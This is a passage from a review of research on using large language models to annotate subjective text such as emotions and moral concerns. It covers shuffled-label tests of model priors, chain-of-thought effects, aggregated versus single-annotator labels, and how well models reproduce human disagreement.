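They also used a dataset of sentences with slurs that some LGBTQ people have reclaimed. Each sentence has one label for whether it is harmful when the writer belongs to the group and another for when the writer doesn't. The prompt never mentioned who was writing, but its examples were all labeled from one of the two perspectives. The more capable models picked up the perspective from the examples and tended to repeat labels that fitted it. These models did noticeably worse with the group members' perspective. The researchers urge "immense caution" in sensitive settings.

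These tests show that the method can accept more than one reading, but not that it recognises a rare one. An annotator who agrees with most people on 95% of texts will have a high acceptance rate even if the model rejects all of their unusual answers. Random labels are also a poor substitute for real mistakes, which usually resemble the right answer. The six colleagues' judgements are more informative. Of the labels that GPT-4o mini rejected, they found 12 of 39 reasonable on SemEval and 6 of 23 on GoEmotions. Replacing the rejected labels automatically would have erased these defensible readings, and the colleagues, all young men with similar backgrounds, may have missed others that an older or more varied group would have accepted.

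A flag means only that the model rates a label as unlikely. The annotator may have clicked the wrong box, or may know something about the writer's community that the model doesn't take into account. The signal may also weaken as models change. On SemEval, GPT-4o mini was less suited to the method than GPT-4. Chochlakis and colleagues attribute this to training that makes models more compliant, so that they copy a label even when they would otherwise have chosen another. They suggest showing a flagged text to its annotator again instead of always accepting the model's correction. The annotator can then fix a mistake or keep the label if it was intended.

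## Examples in the prompt and written-out reasoning

Label-in-a-haystack works because a model's prior expectations can outweigh an example in its prompt. The same tendency is a drawback for anyone who wants a model to label texts the way a particular group of annotators does, because labelled examples are the obvious way to convey that group's habits. Studies from 2024 found that examples often failed to convey those habits, and that asking the model to reason first rarely helped. More recent results are better for examples than for reasoning.

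### Measuring the task prior

Examples can raise a model's score without teaching it which texts carry which labels. They also show which labels are available, how common each one is, which ones occur together and what format the answer should have. To separate these effects, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, drew the texts and the labels for a prompt independently from the same dataset. With three invented examples, the result might look like this:

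| Text | Label in a normal prompt | Label in a shuffled prompt |
|---|---|---|
| My train is two hours late again | Anger | Joy |
| She passed her exam! | Joy | Sadness |
| I still miss my old dog | Sadness | Anger |

The shuffled prompt has realistic texts and labels, but it contains no information about how the two are related. The model's answers after such a prompt therefore estimate its task prior, which is the set of labelling habits it learned in training. If the prompt also contains written reasoning, researchers draw the reasoning independently too. The comment about the exam might then come with an explanation of why someone is angry about a train, followed by the label "sadness".

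Suppose a model's answers match the reference labels on 72 of 100 texts after normal prompts and on 70 after shuffled prompts. The correct pairing of texts and labels then adds only 2 points. If the two sets of answers match each other on 90 texts, the normal answers are 18 points closer to the prior, represented by the shuffled-prompt answers, than to the reference labels. Chochlakis and colleagues call this the pull of the prior and measure it with Jaccard and F1 scores.

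A large pull doesn't prove that the model ignored useful information. A perfect model would give the same answers with either prompt, so it would match its prior on every text. If the reference had a ceiling of 89.6%, as in the earlier example of three annotators, the perfect model's pull would be 10.4 points. The gain from correct pairing is more informative, especially when compared with the score of a fine-tuned classifier, which shows whether the labels contain patterns that a model can learn.

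### Normal and shuffled examples in 2024

Chochlakis and colleagues tested models on 886 tweets from SemEval and 800 comments from GoEmotions. They pooled the 27 GoEmotions emotions into seven clusters (admiration, anger, fear, joy, optimism, sadness and surprise). The models included Google's Gemma with 7 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion, and GPT-3.5, all of which are several generations old. The main experiments used 5, 15 or 25 examples in the prompt and ran each set-up three times.

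Correctly paired examples seldom did better than shuffled ones. For GPT-3.5 the gain was close to zero in every configuration, and the larger Llama 2 gained less than the smaller one. The larger models' answers were closer to their priors than to the reference labels, and only smaller models' answers were sometimes closer to the labels. GPT-3.5's SemEval answers stayed closer to its prior even with 85 examples chosen for their similarity to the tweet in question.

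Demux, a BERT-based classifier fine-tuned on each dataset, scored more than 50% higher than the prompted models on GoEmotions. The labels therefore contain patterns that a model can learn, despite the disagreement among annotators. But Demux was trained on thousands of comments, while the prompted models were given a few dozen at most, and some emotions may have appeared only once or twice in those. Training Demux on the same 25 examples would have been a fairer test of how well each method learns.

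A classifier trained on a language model's labels scores lower than one trained on the stored labels. In their later study of label-in-a-haystack, Chochlakis and colleagues trained Demux on labels that a language model had predicted from examples in the prompt. Its F1 was 0.43 on GoEmotions, compared with 0.65 after training on the stored labels, and 0.61 on SemEval, compared with 0.69.

In the first study, Chochlakis and colleagues also replaced the labels in the prompt with answers the model had given to shuffled prompts, then scored the model against those answers. GPT-3.5 scored almost twice as high as it had against the reference labels. It could evidently follow a labelling scheme that suited its prior, so the answer format and the number of labels weren't the main obstacle. But any single estimate of the prior depends partly on which examples are in the prompt, because two shuffled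 prompts with different examples led to answers that differed about as much as those from two normal prompts.

### Adding written reasoning

An explanation can show why an annotator chose a label, which the label alone doesn't. Chain-of-thought prompting greatly improves performance on mathematics and commonsense questions, but *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it doesn't do so consistently across language tasks. In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) tested it on 100 comments from GoEmotions, again with seven clusters, and 100 from the Reddit moral corpus. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, and small and large versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, again with three runs each. Two experts wrote explanations for the example texts. The main prompts used one expert's explanations, and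 the researchers used the other's to check whether a different but valid explanation changed the answers.

On GoEmotions, reasoning greatly improved the smallest model and hardly changed the best ones. On the moral corpus, it did no better than plain examples. GPT-4o mini did best there with five plain examples, and its scores fell as the researchers added more.

With normal reasoning prompts, the larger models gave answers closer to those they gave with fully shuffled prompts than to the reference labels. The less capable models were more sensitive to the explanations. Their answers changed noticeably when the explanations no longer fitted the texts, but little when only the labels were wrong.

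The experts also rated whether each explanation the models wrote was relevant to the text and plausible, and whether the label followed from it. They didn't rate whether the explanation or the label was correct.

| Model and prompt | Texts | Explanation reasonable | Label follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, normal | Moral corpus | 99% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini, normal | GoEmotions | 95% | 92% |
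| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters), normal | Moral corpus | 92% | 91% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters), normal | GoEmotions | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini, shuffled | Moral corpus | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini, shuffled | GoEmotions | 89% | 94% |

Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that larger models have "reasoning priors", ready-made ways of explaining a text that they use almost regardless of the examples. The emotion ratings fit this well, since GPT-4o mini explained its answers about as sensibly after nonsensical examples as after good ones. The 48% for moral labels fits less well. When the examples contained moral labels that didn't follow from the explanations beside them, about half of GPT-4o mini's own labels didn't follow either. It apparently picked up the mismatch from the prompt, so it wasn't ignoring the examples entirely. This is possibly because many comments in the moral corpus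 have no moral label. Shuffling would often have put an explanation about fairness or harm next to an empty label, which is an easy pattern to copy.

High ratings are also weak evidence that the labels are right. The experts noticed that models routinely missed sarcasm and then explained the literal meaning sensibly. A model that reads "Great, another Monday" literally can explain coherently why the writer is happy.

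### Labels from one annotator or from several

The reference labels could be part of the problem. In GoEmotions, different groups of annotators labelled different comments, so a prompt built from the combined labels may follow one person's standard in the first example and another's in the second. That would make the pattern hard to learn from a few dozen examples. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* by giving the same models either one annotator's labels or the combined labels. They picked five annotators from the moral corpus and six from GoEmotions who had labelled enough texts in common with others. Within each group, the prompts contained the same texts in the same order, so only the labels differed. They then scored each model against new labels from the same source as those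 in its prompt.

With 45 examples and no reasoning, the models usually matched single annotators better than they matched the aggregate. On the moral corpus, the aggregate ranked fourth of six at best and came last for three of the six models. On GoEmotions, it ranked fifth or sixth of seven for five models and second for the other. Its average across both corpora was the 22nd percentile. The published ranks show that a percentile here is the share of all competitors, including the aggregate itself, that ranked lower, so a middling competitor would average about the 42nd percentile, not the 50th.

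The aggregate was already at the 33rd percentile with shuffled prompts, so it matched the models' priors poorly even without correctly paired examples. Its gain from correct pairing was at the 39th percentile, only slightly below the middle, which is weak evidence that combined labels are especially hard to learn from.

The majority rule may also explain some of the low ranking, because it makes labels rarer and F1 tends to be lower for rarer labels.

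The models often agreed more with annotators who were less like the majority. Chochlakis and colleagues correlated each annotator's similarity to the aggregate with the model's score for that annotator, and with its gain over the prior. Of the 24 correlations, 17 were negative, six of them significantly so, and only one was significantly positive. With reasoning in the prompts, the correlations were split between positive and negative. Annotators can differ from the majority for reasons other than carelessness. For example, someone who notices more moral concerns than the others do would match a model that also marks many.

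One annotator of the moral corpus often chose "authority" when a comment merely mentioned an authority figure, and the researchers made this habit explicit in the explanations they wrote for the prompts. Across six models, each with and without reasoning, F1 for this annotator's authority labels was higher with normal prompts than with shuffled ones in 11 of 12 cases, and the average rose from 0.19 to 0.30. For equality, a label the researchers picked at random for comparison, F1 was higher in 9 of 12 cases and the average rose from 0.21 to 0.27, though some cases showed large drops.

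The shuffled prompts used the same annotator's labels, so they would have contained "authority" about as often as the normal ones. The improvement therefore can't come only from seeing the label frequently. A frequent label does give a model more positive examples to learn from, and Chochlakis and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the contrast with equality. The result suggests that models can learn a clear and consistent habit from a prompt, although an F1 of 0.30 is still low.

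As a best case, the researchers compared the models' scores against the aggregate labels with their scores against the annotator they matched best. Two of the three scores rose considerably for every model except the larger Llama 2. Since the researchers chose this annotator from the same results, some of the improvement is probably luck. Demux still scored far higher than the prompted models. The researchers conclude that aggregation explains only part of the gap and that the complexity of the task probably explains much of the rest.

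The way models write out several labels may also contribute. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* that, at each step of an answer, models tended to suppress the probabilities of all labels but one. Larger models concentrated their probability more strongly, even though they ranked the labels better. A model may therefore rank the right emotions near the top and still leave some out of its answer.

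All of these experiments were small. The aggregation study used test sets of 71 or 100 texts, and on 100 texts chance alone typically moves an accuracy of 50% by about 5 points. Its correlations rest on five or six annotators, and the researchers counted the three runs for each as separate data points, which makes the results look more certain than they are. They also ran many significance tests without correcting for the number. The open models in all three 2024 studies ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits, which can lower scores. Chochlakis and colleagues see no reason why compression would favour one set of labels over another, but it could affect the comparison with Demux. Annotators also differ from one another and from the aggregate in many ways at once, so this correlational evidence can't establish that inconsistency is what makes combined labels hard to match.

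### Newer tests of reasoning

Reasoning still makes little difference on average, as Skorski and Landowska found for moral foundations. *Emo-Jev* (2026) compares direct answers with chain of thought for five recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, on eight datasets of emotions and related labels such as humour. Reasoning raised macro F1 in 17 of the 40 comparisons and lowered it in 23, and the average fell from 0.636 to 0.629. If reasoning had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, 17 or fewer improvements would occur about one time in five.

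The effect of reasoning varied by model. DeepSeek did worse with reasoning on all eight datasets, and its average score fell from 0.646 to 0.608. The other four models together improved in 17 comparisons and got worse in 15. GPT-6 Luna and ByteDance's Doubao benefited on average, while Qwen and Gemini did not.

*Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained specifically to reason with models that weren't. The models received written descriptions of the sound and images in video clips, along with the subtitles, and named the emotions in their own words. The reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had no significant advantage over GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, and R1 did slightly worse.

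Chain of thought didn't help either when Shu and colleagues asked models to restore the emotion words that Reddit users had written. This was partly because three Gemma 2 models gave their answer in the required format only 76% of the time with reasoning, compared with 99.9% without it.

Reasoning can also change how many labels a model gives without making it better overall. In *Using Large Language Models to Detect Deliberative Elements in Public Discourse*, Zuurbier (2024) had Llama 3 apply the GoEmotions labels to translated Dutch survey answers about energy policy. With three examples in the prompt, reasoning made the model assign fewer labels, which raised precision from 0.44 to 0.47 and lowered recall from 0.54 to 0.49, while F1 barely changed. The sample was very small and the five annotators agreed barely more often than chance would predict, so this result is only an illustration.

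*Few-shot text-based emotion detection* (2025) also reports no benefit from chain of thought or from a more elaborate method in which the model explores several lines of reasoning. It offers the plausible but untested explanation that people may label perceived emotions without much conscious reasoning, so a detailed written analysis may not resemble what annotators do.

Reasoning does help with some related tasks. *CHEER-Ekman* (2025) tests whether models can recognize when a sentence expresses emotion through the body, as when someone's fists clench in anger. Chain of thought improved the models' scores, and prompts with three reasoning steps did better than prompts with two. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that every family of models it tested made more accurate yes-or-no moral decisions when the models reasoned first. Each task is a single question that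 a model can break into parts. Judging whether an act is wrong also differs from identifying the moral concern a writer expresses, so these gains may not carry over to moral-foundation labels.

### More examples and better-chosen ones

Examples have helped more than written-out reasoning in recent tests. In *Few-shot text-based emotion detection*, six examples raised the macro F1 of Qwen2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters, from 0.63 to 0.70. Google's Gemini scored 0.69 with six examples, 0.76 with 500 and 0.77 with 600. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-3.5 stopped improving on SemEval after 55 examples. Models that can handle much longer prompts may learn more about how a dataset is labeled than those early results suggested. But without a comparison prompt of the same length with the labels shuffled, it's impossible to tell how much of Gemini's gain comes from the pairing of texts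 and labels and how much from learning which labels are common.

Diatlinko, Pavlov and colleagues (2026) used altered labels in *Emotion Recognition Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They tested 15 open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters on two sets of English dialogue. IEMOCAP contains scripted and improvised scenes by actors, and the version used here has four emotion labels. MELD contains lines from the television series *Friends* and has seven. For each line, a program added the most similar lines from the training data and their labels to the prompt.

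On IEMOCAP, the examples improved all 15 models. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters went from a weighted F1 of 0.50 to 0.64 (weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for each label, giving common labels more weight). On MELD, examples improved only five of the 15 models, and the same Qwen model fell from 0.57 to 0.54. Diatlinko and colleagues attribute the difference to the many similar lines in IEMOCAP. If a retrieved example is almost identical to the line being labeled, the model can copy its label. The benefit may be slightly overstated because the researchers reported each model's best result across different numbers of examples.

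Shuffling the labels among the retrieved examples lowered weighted F1 by about 0.02. Replacing them with random labels lowered it by 0.15 to 0.21 on IEMOCAP and by 0.07 to 0.09 on MELD. Diatlinko and colleagues infer that a coherent set of labels matters more than the match between each example and its label.

Another explanation is that shuffled labels can still point to the right answer. Lines that resemble each other often share an emotion, so four of five retrieved examples might be labelled "angry", and four still would be after shuffling. Random labels remove that hint. If this explanation is right, the models relied heavily on the labels in the prompt, at least on IEMOCAP. The test also differs from the one used by Chochlakis and colleagues, who drew the shuffled labels from the whole dataset rather than from a handful of similar texts.

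Similar wording can mislead a model when the emotion differs. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Emotion Recognition via In-Context Learning*, give the example "I'm worried about the upcoming major meeting." A search for similar wording might find a sentence by someone looking forward to the meeting. A sentence about nerves before a big event would be more useful, even though it shares fewer words. Their method works as follows:

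1. A helper classifier, already trained on another emotion dataset, represents each text by its emotional content. The program picks the five labelled examples closest to the new text.
2. The helper adds other likely emotions to each example, with small weights. The original label keeps at least 80% of the weight.
3. The helper also predicts the most likely emotions for the new text, and the prompt asks the language model to consider those before any others.

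They tested five models on four datasets. These are the results for a part of GoEmotions with 19 categories:

| Macro F1 | No examples | Examples with similar wording | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| ChatGPT-Turbo | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

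The full method gave every model its highest macro F1, but not always its highest accuracy. For Mistral-Nemo, accuracy was 36% with the full method and 40% with similarly worded examples. For Llama 3.1, it was 31% with the full method and 36% without examples. Almost 47% of these comments are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would be more accurate than all five models under all three conditions. Ren and colleagues reasonably prefer F1, since such a program would identify no emotions.

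Results with a second helper classifier are more erratic. On EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of conversations, Mistral-Nemo's macro F1 was 0.52 without examples, 0.17 with similarly worded examples and 0.67 with the full method, while its accuracy stayed between 42% and 50%. Swings that large suggest a problem in the scoring or in how the models' answers were processed. Llama 3.1's accuracy on the same dataset fell from 46% without examples to 32% with the full method.

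The gains also can't be credited to the examples alone, because the third step puts the helper model's own prediction into the prompt. The helper was trained on many labelled texts, though not on the dataset under test. On its own, it did better than the language model in half of the 30 accuracy comparisons that Ren and colleagues list. The choice of examples still seems to matter, because the scores of ChatGPT-Turbo and Claude Haiku dropped clearly when they removed the emotionally similar examples and kept the other two steps.

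## Whether models reproduce the spread of human answers

Nearly all the experiments with examples and written reasoning compared one answer per text with one reference label. A model can match every label on such a test without showing which texts people disagree about. This matters to anyone who wants to send doubtful texts to human readers or study which subjects divide people.

### Measures of spread

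To compare spreads, researchers convert the human answers for each text into shares, such as 0.6 for purity and 0.4 for fairness, and do the same with the model's answers. They then measure the spread of each set with entropy, which Mokhberian and colleagues used to find contested tweets. With two labels, entropy runs from 0 bits for a unanimous answer to 1 bit for an even split, and a 60/40 split gives 0.97 bits.

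Two sets of answers can have the same entropy and still favour different labels. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the shares themselves. It averages the two sets label by label and then takes

divergence = entropy of the average − average of the two entropies

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no label in common. Suppose 60% of people answer purity and 40% choose another label, while the model always answers purity. The average of the two distributions is 80/20, which has an entropy of 0.722. The separate entropies are 0.971 and 0, which average 0.485. Subtracting 0.485 from 0.722 gives a divergence of 0.24.

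For a yes-or-no label, a simpler measure is the distance between the two shares, averaged over all texts. Papers call this distributional alignment, although a lower value means a closer match. These are the values for a tweet on which 60% of people choose purity and 40% fairness:

| Model's answers, purity / fairness | Matches the majority | Entropy | Divergence from people | Distance from people |
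|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | Yes | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 90 / 10 | Yes | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 60 / 40 | Yes | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 / 60 | No | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The model in the last row gives the wrong label more often than the right one, but its answers are closer to the human split than those of the model that always gives the right label.

Variance correlation measures whether a model's predictions are uncertain on the same texts that divide people. If a share p of annotators chose a label, the variance is p × (1 − p), which is highest at an even split. The score is the correlation between the human variances and the model's across many texts. It ignores which answer most people chose. Suppose 50%, 80% and 100% of people see purity in three tweets, and a model predicts 50%, 20% and 0%. The variances match, so the correlation is 1, but the model is badly wrong about two of the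 tweets, and its average distance from the human shares is 0.53. Entropy correlation works the same way, with entropy in place of variance.

### Four models on GoEmotions

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the spread of human and model answers on 2,000 GoEmotions comments. They gave four models a zero-shot prompt with all 28 labels and collected 40 answers per comment from each, ten at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable next word. They also tested RoBERTa fine-tuned on GoEmotions, using its label probabilities directly.

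| Model | Divergence | Entropy correlation | Divergence where all annotators agreed | Divergence where no two agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.10 | Not given |

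The prompted models were therefore only slightly more uncertain about comments that divided people than about others. Three of them assigned disapproval far too often, and GPT-5.4 mini and Llama assigned neutral too rarely. Qwen had the lowest divergence of the four, but Inoshita and colleagues attribute this to cautious labeling, because Qwen overused neutral and so made fewer large errors.

For each emotion, they also correlated the share of people who chose it with the share of the model's answers that contained it. Correlations were highest for gratitude, at 0.63 to 0.76, followed by love, at 0.51 to 0.66. They were only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval and 0.06 to 0.18 for realization.

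They explain the differences with a lexical transparency score, which estimates how openly a text's words reveal an emotion. One half is the similarity, as measured by a language model, between the emotion's name and the texts labeled with it. The other half is the share of those texts that contain a word linked to the emotion in a published lexicon. Across the 28 labels, the score correlates at 0.51 with how well the models track people. The similarity half accounts for most of this correlation, since the lexicon half alone correlates at 0.28, which is not statistically significant.

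The explanation is plausible, but people also agree far more on gratitude and love than on nervousness, which the models track as badly as realization. If two groups of annotators would give different shares for nervousness, no model could track both. The correlations therefore reflect both the models' weaknesses and noise in the human shares, and the transparency score may predict either.

Calibration helped a little. Inoshita and colleagues learned a correction for each emotion from the human answers to four-fifths of the comments, then applied it to the remaining fifth. The most successful method, isotonic regression, replaces each of the model's shares with a corrected share while keeping their order. It lowered the divergence by 12% to 14% for three models, for example from 0.58 to 0.50 for Llama, but raised it from 0.45 to 0.47 for Qwen. Even after correction, every model's divergence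 remained well above the fine-tuned classifier's.

The paper concludes that models need training on the dataset to match human uncertainty, and that neither larger models nor better prompts are enough. Its experiment can't support the claim about size or prompts, because all four models are small or inexpensive and they received a single prompt without examples or reasoning.

### What a second group of people would score

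Small groups of people also diverge from one another, so a divergence of 0.45 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1 may be less large than it sounds. Suppose a population is evenly split between two emotions, and two panels of three people are drawn from it. One panel might answer 3 to 0 and the other 1 to 2. Their combined answers are 4 to 2, which has an entropy of 0.918. The panels' own entropies are 0 and 0.918, which average 0.459, so the divergence is 0.918 − 0.459 = 0.46, as high as Qwen's score.

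Chance alone can produce such a result. Two panels of three people from an evenly split population have a divergence of at least 0.46 about 22% of the time, and the average is 0.18. Even a perfect model that answered exactly 50/50 would have an average divergence of 0.09 from panels of this size. With 28 labels, chance differences can be much larger. If two panels of five people each choose five different emotions, and only two of those emotions appear in both panels, the divergence is 0.60.

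Inoshita and colleagues don't report how far one group of people diverges from another, so their scores have no human baseline. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) includes one, comparing people with other people as well as with models on judgements of how likely a statement is. Pooling the answers of all its models brought them closer to the human spread, but not as close as a comparison group of people.

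The sample of 2,000 comments has too many at both extremes of agreement. On 25% of them, no two annotators agreed, compared with 6.3% of the whole dataset, and on another 25% everyone agreed, compared with 13.6%. This has little effect on each model's average divergence, which changes by no more than 0.01 when the three levels of agreement are weighted by their real frequency. The entropy correlations are more doubtful, because a sample with extra cases at both extremes usually gives a higher correlation than the full dataset would.

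The clearest evidence of a real gap comes from the comments on which all annotators chose the same emotion, because chance differences between panels are small there. If 90% of the population would choose that emotion, a perfect model would have a divergence of about 0.05 from a unanimous panel. The prompted models had divergences between 0.31 and 0.56. This fits poorly with the paper's title, since the models do poorly on the labels themselves for these comments.

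Some of that trouble may come from a difference in instructions. The models were prompted to select all emotions that apply, while the GoEmotions annotators marked only those they felt reasonably confident about. A model that always gave the emotion annotators unanimously chose plus one extra would have a divergence of 0.31, which is Qwen's score.

Extra labels also make entropy harder to interpret. A model that answers "anger and annoyance" 40 times out of 40 is consistent, but its entropy is 1 bit, the same as if half its answers were anger and half annoyance. This probably explains why GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same entropy correlation at temperature 0 (0.22), where its answers should hardly vary, as at temperature 1 (0.21). Its apparent uncertainty seems to come mostly from the number of labels it gives per answer, not from variation between answers.

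The fine-tuned classifier may also have had an unfair advantage. Inoshita and colleagues don't say they kept the 2,000 comments out of its training data, so it could have been trained on the same answers it was tested on.

A repeat of the test on 2,000 EmoBank sentences compared the models' ratings with the average human ratings, not with their spread. Correlations ranged from 0.49 (Qwen) to 0.67 (GPT-5.4 mini) for valence, and from 0.19 to 0.34 for arousal and dominance. Qwen had the smallest average error but the weakest correlation on all three dimensions, because its ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale. The models were prompted to rate how the text "makes you feel as a reader", whereas the annotators had judged how an average reader would feel.

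### Asking one model many times

When ten people disagree about a tweet, each would probably give much the same answer if asked again, because views on a subject such as the police are fairly stable. If a model gives ten different answers to the same question, they differ because the software picks words partly at random, and they do not represent ten readers with stable views. Inoshita and colleagues make this point, and treat repeated answers only as a way to estimate the model's probabilities.

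The temperature setting also changes the spread of a model's answers. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to purity and 40% to fairness. Its answers will split 60/40 at temperature 1, about 64/36 at 0.7 and about 79/21 at 0.3, and at 0 they will all be purity. Pooling equal numbers of answers from all four temperatures, as Inoshita and colleagues did, gives about 76/24. This distortion adds only 0.02 to the divergence in this example, but nothing equivalent affects human answers.

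Asking several different models comes closer to asking different people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models repeat yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, including one on moral rhetoric and one on emotive rhetoric. The three researchers also labelled the texts independently. They measured the models' disagreement on each text as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of models answering yes. In the seven tasks on which the researchers agreed best, this measure averaged 0.075 when all three gave the same answer and 0.250 when they split. The higher figure is about what you would get if two of the 13 models dissented.

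Disagreement among models can point to contested texts. Nakamura and colleagues found that disagreement among repeated runs of a single model can too, with varying success. Some of these labels are highly contested. In the emotive rhetoric task, any two of the three people agreed on only 53% of the texts, and their alpha was −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

But a group of models is not a sample of the public. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports that all the models it tested tended to err in the same direction on the same dataset. In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) found that a mixture of models can produce overall label shares similar to people's, while the models disagree with each other in different patterns than people do. Their task was natural language inference,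 judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

### Asking for a proportion

A researcher can also ask a model directly what share of annotators would choose a label. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared this with repeated sampling. They tested 60 settings, covering every combination of five model sizes, three kinds of reasoning, prompts with and without five examples, and the two ways of getting a proportion. The data were hate-speech labels, preferences between chatbot replies, and GoEmotions, which they turned into three yes-or-no tasks on whether a comment expresses a positive emotion, a negative one, or an ambiguous one such as surprise.

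Asking a model for a proportion gave a higher variance correlation than sampling its answers repeatedly in 95% of 120 paired comparisons. On contested texts, it gave a smaller distance from the human answers in 98% of comparisons. Repeated sampling predicted the majority label better about 72% of the time.

The wording of the prompts explains part of this result. When Ni and colleagues sampled ten answers, they asked each time for the label that annotators would most likely choose. A model that correctly predicted a 60/40 split among people should give the majority label all ten times, which puts it 0.40 away from the human share. On the contested GoEmotions comments, the sampled answers were indeed between 0.24 and 0.50 away. The comparison shows that asking for a proportion works better, but it isn't a fair test of how much of the spread in human answers would appear if models were simply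 asked to label a text many times.

### Reasoning and disagreement

The three kinds of reasoning were direct answers from ordinary chat models, chain of thought from the same models, and answers from reasoning models. Developers train chat models largely on human preferences between replies. They train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. These are the average results for GoEmotions when models stated a proportion and saw no examples:

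| | Positive | Negative | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Variance correlation, 1,000 random comments (higher is better)** | | | |
| Chat models, direct answer | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Chat models, chain of thought | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Reasoning models | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| **Distance, 200 contested comments (lower is better)** | | | |
| Chat models, direct answer | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
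| Chat models, chain of thought | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Reasoning models | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Across all five datasets, the reasoning models beat the chat models in only 18% of comparisons on contested texts, and results on random texts were mixed. Measured by distance, chat models did better with chain of thought than with a direct answer in 70% of comparisons on contested texts and 72% on random ones.

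Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart gave very different proportions. R1's responses usually described all annotators as applying the guidelines in the same way, while the chat model's described how people with different backgrounds might react. This fits the idea that training on problems with one right answer leads a model to answer other questions as if they had one too. But the study can't isolate the effect of that training, because four of the five reasoning models were smaller models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output without reinforcement learning.

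Distance on the contested comments also doesn't show whether a model can tell a contested comment from a clear one, because a model can score well just by answering near the middle. On each of these comments, at least two annotators disagreed with the majority, which with five annotators means a split of 3 to 2. A program that always answered "50%" would be off by only 0.10, less than any model in the table, including the classifier. Variance correlation on random comments does test whether models can tell the difference, and on that measure the reasoning models did no worse than the others.

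Even the random comments were more contested than usual, because Ni and colleagues kept only texts with at least four annotators, and GoEmotions used more than three for a comment only if the first three chose no emotion in common. Those three could still have agreed that the emotion was negative, for example if they chose anger, annoyance and disapproval, so the yes-or-no tasks are easier than choosing from the full list of labels.

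On GoEmotions, the fine-tuned classifiers again did best, this time on comments that Ni and colleagues had kept out of the training data. This supports Inoshita and colleagues' ranking, despite the doubt about their classifier. DeBERTa needed 2,000 training comments with several human answers each. Putting five examples in a prompt instead helped on some datasets and hurt on others.

Chain of thought seems to help models reproduce disagreement, although it hardly helped them match aggregated labels in the earlier tests. Both findings can hold because a model's estimate can move closer to the human split without changing the majority label. Suppose 70% of people see anger in a comment, and a model's estimate moves from 95% to 75% after it writes out its reasoning. The majority label is still "anger", so accuracy doesn't change, but the distance from the human share falls from 0.25 to 0.05.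 Ni and colleagues also told models to consider why annotators might disagree, which gives the reasoning a purpose it lacks when the prompt asks only for labels. Chain of thought did improve F1 on majority labels in 66% of their comparisons, but the average changes on GoEmotions were small when the prompt included no examples: from 0.61 to 0.64 for positive emotions, from 0.56 to 0.57 for negative ones, and from 0.44 to 0.43 for ambiguous ones.

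*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) found that a single model can also move closer to the spread of human answers while becoming less accurate. The study used natural language inference questions that 100 people had answered, and recorded the probabilities that seven reasoning models gave to each answer before and after reasoning. On one of three sets of questions, six of the seven models were closer to the human spread after reasoning, while five were less accurate.

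They then inserted one model's written reasoning into another model's prompt. On that set, the choice of reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy, so models that received the same reasoning nearly always gave the same answer. The divergence depended mostly on which model received the reasoning (83% of the variation). The reasoning text apparently determines which answer a model ranks first, while the model's existing tendencies determine how much probability the other answers keep. This also helps explain why reasoning often leaves accuracy unchanged or lowers it, because the text can lead a model to the wrong answer.

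### Moral foundations

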